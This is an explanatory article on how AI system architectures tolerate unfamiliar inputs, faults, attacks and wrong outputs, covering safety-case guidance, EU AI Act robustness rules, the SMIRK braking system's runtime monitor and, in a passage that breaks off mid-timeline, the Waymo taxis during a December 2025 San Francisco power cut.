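# How AI architectures tolerate unfamiliar inputs, internal faults, attacks and wrong outputs, and what a safety case must show

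## What tolerance means and what a safety case has to show

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to stay safe while one of its parts is not working correctly. Engineers have built it into aircraft, railway signalling and nuclear plants for decades. Machine-learned models create new problems for fault tolerance. Their behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A model may find pedestrians in a camera image, or classify medical scans as benign or malignant. In use, it will encounter inputs unlike its training data, faults in the hardware and software that run it, and sometimes attacks. It will also give some wrong answers when none of these problems is present.

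When part of an AI system receives a bad input, fails, comes under attack or gives a wrong answer, whether anyone is harmed depends largely on the system's architecture. The architecture is the arrangement of models, ordinary software, sensors, hardware and people through which a model's output reaches the world. Tolerance means keeping the whole system safe despite such a problem in one part. Before the system goes into service, its developer usually has to convince a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor that the architecture can do this, and normally presents a safety case to do so.

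### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts nearly the same definition and adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The evidence consists of tests, analyses and records, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe.

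NCC Group (2026), a security and assurance company, explains the scheme using the claim that a car is roadworthy. The evidence is a certificate from the MOT, the yearly inspection that British law requires for most cars more than three years old. The argument would be that the inspection covers the brakes, tyres, steering and lights, that the condition of these parts decides whether the car is roadworthy, and that the tester was competent. People tend to leave the argument unstated, and it is often the weak part. The certificate records the car's condition on the day of the test, so if the owner has since driven 10,000 miles, the tyres may be bald even though the certificate is still valid.

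Safety engineers call such a reason for doubting an argument a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a report sponsored by the British defence laboratory Dstl, contains generic templates for defeaters and a template for an architecture in which a safety monitor supervises a system with at least one learned element. Writing the doubts next to the claims gives a reviewer something to check.

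The "stated environment" is the system's operating domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as road type, weather and speed. Hawkins and colleagues divide the top-level claim at the boundary of this domain. One branch of the argument covers operation inside the domain, and another has to show that the system remains sufficiently safe outside it, whether a human has taken over as planned or the system has left it by accident. They assume an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" rather than giving one, because it depends on law, ethics and how people perceive the risk.

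### From fault to failure

The same car shows the difference between a fault, an error and a failure, which everyday speech mixes up. A rust hole in a brake pipe is a fault. When the driver presses the pedal, fluid escapes and the pressure in the pipe is lower than it should be. This wrong state inside the system is an error. If the car then does not stop as the driver demands, that is a failure. A fault can lie dormant for months before it causes an error, and something may catch the error before it becomes a failure.

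Modern car brakes have two separate hydraulic circuits, so a burst pipe disables only one of them, and a warning lamp lights up when fluid is lost. A better coating on the pipe would have prevented the fault, whereas the second circuit tolerates it by letting the car brake after the pipe has burst.

For a learned model, the chain might start with a training set that contains too few pictures of people at night. The network then computes too low a score for a pedestrian in dark clothing and reports an empty road. This is a failure of the model but only a fault in one part of the vehicle. The vehicle can still stop the chain if another sensor or a simpler piece of software detects the obstacle.

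The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, uses this division to organise its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). The computation level covers the trained algorithm and its supporting software and hardware. Work there is mostly prevention, through better data, better training, better code and suitable chips, while work at the architecture level is mostly tolerance. A third level, the platform, concerns what the finished car or diagnostic application should and should not do. In the club's example of a self-driving car, planning a route is a computation, while the sanity checks on the route and the health checks on the sensors belong to the architecture.

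Prevention is still necessary, but it misses many problems in a learned model, and tolerance has to deal with those.

### Five conditions that the architecture has to tolerate

SCSC-153B contains five tolerance objectives, numbered ARC1-1 to ARC1-5. Each names a condition, and the discussion of most of them covers how the architecture can detect that condition and how it should respond.

ARC1-1 covers failures of the sub-systems that feed the model, such as a camera or position receiver. The architecture has to monitor the health of each sub-system, normally with built-in tests that run periodically or on demand. When it detects a fault, it can keep using the last good value, substitute a constant safe value, take the value from another sub-system, or declare the model's output incorrect. The right choice depends on the quantity. For example, the last good speed reading is still useful after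 a tenth of a second, but after a minute using it may be worse than having no reading.

In ARC1-2, the sensors are working and the input is genuine, but it is inconsistent with the model's training data. Such an out-of-range input ("out-of-distribution" in the research literature) is also unlike the testing and validation data, so past test results offer little reassurance about the model's answer. The club distinguishes this from a change in how often each class appears. For example, developers may have added synthetic pictures of a rare class until it was as common in the training data as any other. The class is still rare on the road, but each picture of it can be consistent with the training data.

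An input may be out of range because the data covers the operating domain badly or because someone is using the system outside that domain. The club treats the first case mainly as a matter for better data and the second as the concern of ARC1-2, but concedes that the line between them is not always clear. The system detects such inputs with a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and can reject them. Available detectors range from simple limits on each input value to ensembles of models. The club suggests responding with the same substitutions as for a broken sensor, or moving the input to the nearest one that is consistent with the data. The last option needs care, because replacing an image of an unfamiliar obstacle with the nearest familiar image could remove the obstacle from view.

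ARC1-3 covers faults inside the computation. Conventional software has long had defences against these, such as exception handling and watchdog timers, which raise an alarm when a program stops responding, but they don't catch everything. On graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks, many hardware faults cause silent data corruption, which changes a result without raising an error signal. The club therefore points to methods that compare a network's intermediate values with what was normal during training. It also mentions a defence that needs less computation. In some image classifiers, a random bit flip tends to change the answer to one of a few classes, so the system can repeat the calculation whenever it outputs one of those classes. If the flip was temporary, the second answer should be right.

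ARC1-4, adversarial attempts to disrupt the computation, covers more than a machine-learning researcher might expect from the name. Much research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model confidently wrong. The club also includes poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained networks, compromised software libraries, and inputs that don't change the answer but make the model use too much time or energy. It leaves staff screening and the protection of design documents to ordinary security engineering. A system could respond to attack code by reloading the original software from a protected store, but the club requires that the store itself be secure, that the system be able to do without the processing during the reload, and that mistaken detections be rare enough.

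ARC1-5 concerns incorrect outputs, whatever their cause. The club's reason for it is that, if every incorrect output counts as a failure, even the best learned model probably has an error density orders of magnitude above that of conventional safety-critical code. The club gives no figures, but a rough calculation shows the scale. A classifier that is right 99.9 per cent of the time and handles ten images a second makes about 36 mistakes an hour. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, allows a continuously operating safety function at its second-highest integrity level less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The two figures measure different things, since most misread images do no harm, but they differ by a factor of more than 100 million, and better training alone seems unlikely to close that gap.

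The club wrote in 2022 that it did not yet judge these objectives "proven through use", and that their justification was stronger in theory than in practice. It has also changed the wording of ARC1-2, which in the 2020 edition referred to training, test and verification data. The club replaced this with "training inputs" because the older phrase suited supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but not reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards.

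The Safety Critical Systems Club published version 4, numbered SCSC-153C, in February 2024. The catalogue entry for *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) repeats the aim and scope of the earlier text and announces no change to the objectives. The club's companion file, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), explains that the club removed comparisons with other guidance from the main document because it considered confidence in the document's content to be established by then. The SCSC Newsletter (2025) describes version 4 as the culmination of the original group's work, on which a new Safe AI Working Group is building. In May 2026, however, the club's web page for the *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still presented version 3 as the guidance. None of these sources points to a revision of the five objectives, but a developer who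 cites one by number should check it against the 2024 text.

### Three architecture patterns

For ARC1-5, the club outlines three arrangements. They differ in what can stop a wrong output from affecting the world, and therefore in what the safety case has to prove.

A **validity checker** is conventional software that examines each output of the model and makes the system run the model again if the output fails. Repeating the same input helps only if the computation contains a random element. A deterministic network will repeat its mistake, so the system has to adjust the input slightly before the second attempt. The approach is simple, but according to the club, it is difficult to design a checker that protects enough without constraining the model unduly. A checker can easily reject a planned route that leaves the road. To confirm that a camera image contains no pedestrian, however, it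 would need to solve much of the problem the model was meant to solve. The safety case must also cover what happens when repeated attempts fail, since a moving vehicle cannot wait for long.

**Parallel computations with a voter.** Several distinct models process the same input, and a voting or averaging function combines their answers. The idea comes from avionics, which uses duplicate or triplicate channels. Machine-learning engineers also combine models into ensembles, but usually to improve average performance rather than to catch rare wrong answers. Separate channels may be easier to produce with machine learning than with hand-written software, but it is harder to make them different enough, particularly if they share large amounts of training data. Models trained on the same pictures may all miss the same pedestrian, and the voter would then pass on their shared error. The safety case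 therefore needs evidence of how often the channels fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

**An AI channel beside a conventional channel.** One channel contains the learned model, which performs well but may produce unsafe outputs. The other runs traditional software that always behaves safely but performs poorly, perhaps very poorly. A safety switch, which works much like the validity checker, decides which channel controls the system. The conventional channel is a fallback, meaning the simpler behaviour, second channel or human that takes control when the model cannot be relied on.

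The arrangement with a safety switch is attractive because much of the safety case can rest on the switch and the conventional channel, which are software that engineers already know how to verify. The club concludes that the model itself may then need a lower level of assurance, although how far a developer may relax the demands on it is disputed. The arrangement works only if the switch can recognise unsafe outputs, which is the same difficulty the validity checker faces, and if there is a behaviour that is always safe. A robot arm in a factory can usually just stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car that stops in the wrong place creates a new hazard.

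### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts similar demands on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI systems that are themselves certain regulated products or safety components of them. Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

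Paragraph 4 covers robustness. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, in particular those that stem from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, a description that fits both the voter and the safety switch. If a system goes on learning in use, its provider must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. None of the five tolerance objectives includes this duty.

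Paragraph 5 requires the system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

| Condition in SCSC-153B | Nearest requirement in Article 15 |
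|---|---|
| Failed input sub-systems | Paragraph 4: faults in the system or its environment |
| Inputs inconsistent with training inputs | Paragraph 4: inconsistencies in the system or its environment |
| Faults internal to the computation | Paragraph 4: errors and faults within the system |
| Adversarial disruption | Paragraph 5: attacks on data, components, inputs and the model |
| Incorrect outputs | Paragraph 4: errors within the system, with redundancy as a possible remedy |

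The match is close but inexact in places. Article 15(4) of the Act does not mention training inputs, so it covers an out-of-range input only as one of the "inconsistencies". Article 15 also does not require a safety case or set a level of risk. Article 9, on risk management, requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a provider could use a safety case to address both articles together.

Article 15 mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are among the products that have their own approval rules. For these products, the Act only requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing further rules under the sectoral laws.

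The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Late standards were a main reason for the delay. In May 2023 the European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects, by the end of April 2025, and they missed that date. A provider who follows one of these standards is presumed to conform to the law once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Where no such standard exists, the provider has to argue from the wording of the article, and "as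 resilient as possible" can be read in many ways.

### Three other documents

Developers of road vehicles and other autonomous systems also work with more specialised guidance.

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

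UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product must address and leaves the design to the developer. The engineer Philip Koopman originated the standard, according to the programme of the Safety Critical Systems Club's annual symposium (2026). *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes safety cases as having been best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 was published.

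SACE, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, provides reusable argument patterns and an eight-stage process that runs from defining the operating context to verification. One stage covers operation outside the defined context, including how the system recognises the boundary, crosses it and minimises risk beyond it. Version 1.1 (July 2026) mainly revises the verification stage.

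### The shape of a tolerance claim

These documents differ in scope, but a claim of tolerance under any of them consists of four statements: the condition arises, the system detects it in time, the response is safe, and the response remains available. The car's second brake circuit shows why a case needs all four. When a pipe bursts, the lamp must come on before the driver needs full braking, the remaining circuit must be able to stop the car, even if over a longer distance, and whatever burst the first pipe must not have ruined the other.

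The statement that the condition arises defines what the system is supposed to tolerate and how often to expect it. Its evidence comes from hazard analysis and operating records. If nobody has listed a condition, the safety case contains no claim about it, which is why Hawkins and colleagues ask for a separate argument that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete and correct.

Detection must be accurate, and fast enough for the system to respond before harm occurs. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so a monitor that is always right but half a second late may be useless. Engineers can measure detection by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults to see how the system responds. The corresponding test for attacks is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Stopping only attacks designed without that knowledge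 does not show that a defence would stop a serious attacker.

The response must be safe where it happens, even after a false alarm, when a monitor has rejected something acceptable. If the response is emergency braking, every false alarm puts the driver behind at risk, and the safety case has to count those events too.

Let r be the rate at which the condition arises, d the share of cases that the system detects in time, a the share of detected cases in which the response is available, and s the share of those in which the response is safe. If every unhandled case is dangerous, the rate of dangerous events is r × (1 − d × a × s), excluding those that false alarms cause. If the condition arises once in 100 hours, d is 99 per cent, and a and s are both 99.9 per cent, there is one dangerous event in about 8,300 hours. A perfect response would improve this only to one in 10,000 hours, because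 the system would still fail to detect 1 per cent of cases in time.

Availability is the easiest figure to get wrong. The formula should use the backup's availability at the moments when the condition has arisen, which can be lower than on ordinary days. Old brake fluid, for example, can boil in both brake circuits on the same long descent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Where such a cause exists, a record of working on 999 ordinary days out of 1,000 does not justify putting 99.9 per cent into the formula.

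## An emergency braking system that rejects unfamiliar objects

An automatic brake for pedestrians can cause harm by failing to brake for a person, or by braking hard for a traffic cone while another car follows close behind. Unnecessary braking becomes likely when a camera model classifies an object unlike anything in its training data as a person. SMIRK, a research system from Sweden, has a runtime monitor that should reject such objects before the car brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned parts. The code, data and test results are also public, so outsiders can check the argument against them.

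The team came from RISE, a Swedish research institute, and several engineering companies. They built SMIRK inside a commercial driving simulator and limited its operating domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line.

### From radar to brake

The radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary software calculates how long the car would take to hit it if neither changed speed or direction. If the time is less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. A car travelling at 70 kilometres an hour would reach this threshold about 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian.

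If YOLOv5 finds no pedestrian, SMIRK does nothing. If it finds one with a confidence of at least 0.448, the image goes to the monitor, and then to a set of hand-written rules that catch physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes with full force only if the detection passes both checks.

The monitor and the rules can therefore cancel braking but never start it. If YOLOv5 fails to detect a person, no later step will detect them. If the monitor wrongly rejects a detection of a real person, the car does not brake, and the driver is the only fallback.

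The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The first half compresses an image to 1,024 numbers, about 3 per cent of its original size, and the second half tries to rebuild the image from them. Training adjusts both halves until the copies of the training images are as close to the originals as possible. Because the network has practised only on familiar images, it should make poor copies of unfamiliar ones. SMIRK measures the difference as the mean squared error:

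e = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of values in the image, xᵢ is an original value and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt one. If e exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 per cent of the full range.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object was too small a part of the image to change the error much. They then cropped the image to the box YOLOv5 had drawn and stretched the crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian, which worked best of the three cropping methods they tried. The monitor in the final system therefore mainly checks the object, not the scene around it.

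SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the monitor rejects once stays rejected whatever later images show. A single false alarm by the monitor therefore cancels braking for the whole encounter, whereas a single miss by YOLOv5 may delay braking by only a tenth of a second, the time until the next image.

### Two hazards and their limits

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system and works down to the learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification on data not used in training, and deployment. Each stage ends with its own part of the argument, and the full process requires 34 documents and other items of evidence.

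At a workshop, the team identified two hazards. The first is missing a pedestrian, which has very high severity, but they rated its controllability as high because the driver can still brake. The second is braking when there is no pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also kill, and they rated its controllability as very low because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

They then turned each hazard into numerical requirements. Within 50 metres, the component may miss pedestrians in at most 7 per cent of images. Within 80 metres, it must detect them correctly in at least 93 per cent of images and may make at most one false detection per thousand images. A separate requirement limits repeated misses within half a second, since several misses in a row are more dangerous than one.

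The 93 per cent figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the limits on misses and false detections draw on earlier research. The team checked that 93 per cent in simulation, but none of the three figures is based on an acceptable accident rate. A reviewer who accepts that SMIRK meets its limits can still ask why 7 per cent is the right limit.

### Results of the independent verification

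Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and the unfamiliar objects were cubes and pyramids. None of these had appeared in the development data, which contained two men, one woman and some cylinders.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | YOLOv5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
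| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

YOLOv5 alone failed the limit on false detections. Within 80 metres, the monitor cut them from 330 to 23, which is well inside the limit. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians over the same distance from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, where the total rose from 165 to 2,927. (One table in the paper prints 2,972 for this distance as well, but two other tables and the arithmetic give 2,927.)

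Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table casts doubt on this. The original requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, whereas the results section uses a limit of 3 per cent. YOLOv5 meets both limits without the monitor but only the looser one with it.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with other objects. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian in the first image after the four-second limit, and never braked for the other objects. It avoided a collision with 23 of the pedestrians. In the other two encounters, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres from the car.

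### What the overall figures hide

The verification report also divides the results by type of pedestrian:

| Pedestrians | Misses, YOLOv5 alone | Misses with monitor | Added by monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Female | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

Male pedestrians account for about 92 per cent of the added misses. This is weak evidence about men in general, because every male pedestrian in the verification data is the same figure, the construction worker. YOLOv5 missed him in only 54 of 69,292 images. The monitor then rejected thousands of these correct detections, presumably because nobody dressed like him had appeared in the monitor's training data.

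The paper does not give the construction worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but its other figures allow an estimate. Each type of pedestrian went through the same scripted movements, so he should appear in about a third of the 92,028 close images of pedestrian scenes, or roughly 30,700. The 2,546 added misses alone are about 8.3 per cent of these. SMIRK passes the 7 per cent limit for all pedestrians together but probably fails it for the construction worker, even though its operating domain explicitly includes male road workers, whose work puts them in the road.

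Borg and colleagues separately examined children, the group for whom YOLOv5 performed worst, and showed that the requirements still held for them within the specified distances. They did not do the same for the group that the monitor handled worst. The system tests did not reveal the problem either, because only four of the 25 encounters involved the construction worker and SMIRK braked in all four.

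In earlier testing on the internal test data, with a different man and woman, the monitor added only 20 misses within 50 metres, less than a hundredth of the number it added in the verification. A monitor's false alarm rate on one set of people can be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

By contrast, the overall false detection rate of 0.21 per cent makes YOLOv5 look better than it is, mostly because the team put so few unfamiliar objects into the test. By subtraction, only 708 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres came from scenes with cubes or pyramids, and YOLOv5 drew a pedestrian's box on 306 of them, or 43 per cent. The other 24 false detections were boxes that overlapped a real pedestrian too little to count as correct, so braking would still have been right. The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that YOLOv5 had taken for a person, which is a stronger result than the fall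 in the overall rate from 0.21 to 0.015 per cent suggests.

Average detection rates also hide weak spots in real traffic images. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a newer detector, YOLOv12, on photographs from American roads. It found 65 per cent of people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 58 per cent on rainy nights and 5 out of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few for a firm conclusion, and Herd and colleagues propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation, with a measure of its uncertainty. A safety case can then exclude fog from the operating domain or require more testing in fog.

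### How far the SMIRK case reaches

The unfamiliar objects in SMIRK's tests were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, each crossing the road at right angles and at the same speed in the image data. Real roads have deer, bin bags, advertising figures and people pushing prams. Rejecting every pyramid is weak evidence of how SMIRK would handle any of these, because a plain geometric shape differs from a person more than many of them do.

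The monitor also switches off when an object is closer than 10 metres. At that range the reconstruction errors for cylinders and people overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. The team attributes this to the training images, most of which showed pedestrians farther away. Only YOLOv5 and the hand-written rules therefore check an object that suddenly appears within that range.

The simulator limits the evidence. Apart from drifting clouds, a scene contains only what a script puts there. All pedestrians return the same radar signal, and all other objects share a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic radar signals might have changed the system tests.

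Security had low priority because ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, excludes deliberate attacks. The safety case also covers only the problems that machine learning introduces. RISE says on its *SMIRK* project page that it assumes compliance with ISO 26262 and gives no assurance for the third-party tools. It also forbids using the software in real vehicles.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

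SMIRK's monitor applies the same test to every input, but inputs can cause problems for different reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three reasons, using a traffic-sign detector built for European cars as its example.

The Safety Critical Systems Club also separates the first two. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the detector's operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. In the third case, the training images cover the sign but the model has still learned it badly, for example because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings gave poor results on this sign. Collecting more images may not help, because the fault lies in the training.

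The construction worker belongs to the second group, since he is inside SMIRK's domain but absent from its development data. Pedestrians partly in view at the edge of the image seem closer to the third. The data requirements included such partial views, yet YOLOv5 missed these pedestrians in 165 of 1,031 verification images (16 per cent). The monitor raised the miss rate to 22 per cent. It could not correct the original misses because it examines only what YOLOv5 has found.

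### Ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs

Range limits apply to properties that people can understand, such as the brightness of an image or the height of an aircraft. The developer records the normal range of each property, and the system rejects any input outside it. Such rules need little computing power, and an assessor can verify them line by line. But an image of a cone on a sunny road has ordinary brightness and contrast, so these limits may let it through. Each new limit also adds false alarms. If each of four limits rejects 1 per cent of normal images, together they can reject up to 4 per cent.

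Distance measures usually work on features, the internal values that a neural network computes from an image. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The vector z contains the features of the new input, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by this variation makes an unusual combination of features stand out even when each value is normal, which separate range limits cannot do. The monitor could instead use the distance to the nearest training examples, which requires no assumption about the shape of the data but means the system must store and search many examples. Both methods depend on the features, so if the network gives a cone almost the same features as a person, the distance will be small and the monitor will accept the cone.

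With an ensemble, the developer trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. This comes closer to checking whether the answer is right, because it compares answers. However, it multiplies the computation needed, and shared training data weakens it just as it weakens a voter.

An autoencoder works directly on the input and can learn from ordinary training images alone. Its main weakness, as SMIRK shows, is that a poor copy does not show why it is poor. Unusual clothing can raise the error as much as an unusual object. An autoencoder can also copy a plain unfamiliar object quite well, because there is so little detail to get wrong.

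A monitor can also check the model's output against a second sensor instead of testing whether the input is familiar. This helps only if the second sensor can measure the same thing.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

All these methods except the ensemble and the second sensor measure how unusual an input is. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that this is the wrong target for a safety monitor. A model often answers correctly on unfamiliar inputs, because it is trained to generalise beyond its examples, and it also makes mistakes on familiar ones. Safety depends on whether the particular model handles the input correctly. Two models trained on the same data can fail on different inputs, so a monitor based only on the data cannot be right for both.

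Developers still have a practical reason to measure unfamiliarity. During operation nobody supplies the correct answer, so the system cannot count its own errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers use changes in the data as a substitute for measuring performance. They have to test how good a substitute this is for each model separately.

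In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that had not appeared in training. The model made an error in 20.2 per cent of the images, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the runway.

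They placed three monitors in series. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the specified approach path. The second checked that four image properties were within set limits: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. The third rejected an image if values inside the model fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections during training.

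| Monitor | Wrong answers still accepted (share of all images) | Correct answers rejected (share of all images) | Share of rejected images with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | n/a |
| Approach path | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Values inside the model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column, derived from the published figures, supports the argument of Guérin and his colleagues. If a monitor rejected images at random, the model would have been wrong on 20.2 per cent of the rejected images. The two monitors that check only the conditions and the image do hardly better, at 22 and 21 per cent. The monitor that looks inside the model reaches 38 per cent.

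Together, the three monitors remove almost half of the errors, but they also reject about 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left errors in 12.0 per cent of all images, compared with 10.5 per cent with the monitors. Among the accepted images, the error rate falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because the approach-path monitor is meant to enforce the operating domain even where the model happens to be right. A safety case may need this enforcement because it contains no evidence about performance outside the domain. The case should then claim only that the system stays within its domain, not that the monitor catches wrong answers.

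Dario and colleagues also damaged the images with blur, fog, brightness changes and random noise. Under the mildest noise, the model was wrong on 31.9 per cent of images. The monitor of image properties caught every error, but it rejected 99.8 per cent of all images, including nearly all those the model got right. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the same monitor caught errors in only 6.0 per cent of all images. The monitor inside the model, the best of the three on normal images, did badly on damaged ones. Under the strongest noise, the model failed on 81.6 per cent of images, and this monitor caught errors in only 4.7 per cent. Noise that disturbs the model also disturbs the internal values the monitor depends on, so the two can fail together.

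The team concludes that the monitors currently reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems. A pilot who loses the runway display in two images out of five will probably stop relying on it. If the monitor hands control to people or a remote service, frequent rejections can also overload them, as happened with driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco.

### Choosing the threshold

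Most monitors have a threshold, and changing it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower limit on reconstruction error, SMIRK would reject more unfamiliar objects but also more real people, and raising the limit would have the opposite effect. A better monitor can improve this tradeoff, but the developer still has to choose a threshold.

The right point depends on how often each situation occurs and how bad each mistake is. Let p be the share of radar alerts that people cause. Let f be the share of people whom the model detects but the monitor rejects, and g the share of other objects that the model takes for people but the monitor stops. If one missed pedestrian counts as much as k cases of ghost braking, the monitor reduces the total harm when:

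(1 − p) × g > k × p × f

In SMIRK's verification images within 80 metres, g is about 43 per cent and f is about 1.8 per cent. With k set at 10 for illustration, the monitor is worth having if people cause less than about 70 per cent of the alerts. If every pedestrian looked like the construction worker, f would be about 5 per cent and the limit would drop to about 46 per cent.

These rates are per image, and the rate per encounter could be considerably worse because a rejected object stays rejected. The value of g comes from cubes and pyramids in a simulator, so it could be much lower for objects on real roads. The same monitor and threshold might therefore make a car safer on an empty country road but more dangerous beside roadworks.

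## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

When SMIRK's monitor rejects a detection, a driver can still brake, but a driverless taxi needs another fallback. Waymo uses remote assistance. When a car cannot determine with enough confidence how to proceed, it stops and sends a request for help to staff elsewhere. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars sent more requests than staff could promptly answer.

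### A foreseen input in unforeseen numbers

Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic signals. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. In some cases a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo had chosen to err towards asking out of caution in the early stages of deployment, its lawyer explained at a January 2026 hearing (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026), and this approach had worked in smaller outages.

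Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on December 20, a figure that presumably includes repeated crossings of the same junction. A single dark signal was therefore inside the cars' operating domain, and they generally recognised it. But the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars meeting dark signals during the same few hours. A runtime monitor that checks one car's camera images cannot detect this, because a dark signal looks the same whether or not the rest of the city has power.

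The city's side of the story comes mainly from the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments too. Together with Waymo's filing and the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), it gives this timeline:

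| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals; the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way and delays it by 40 minutes |
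| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
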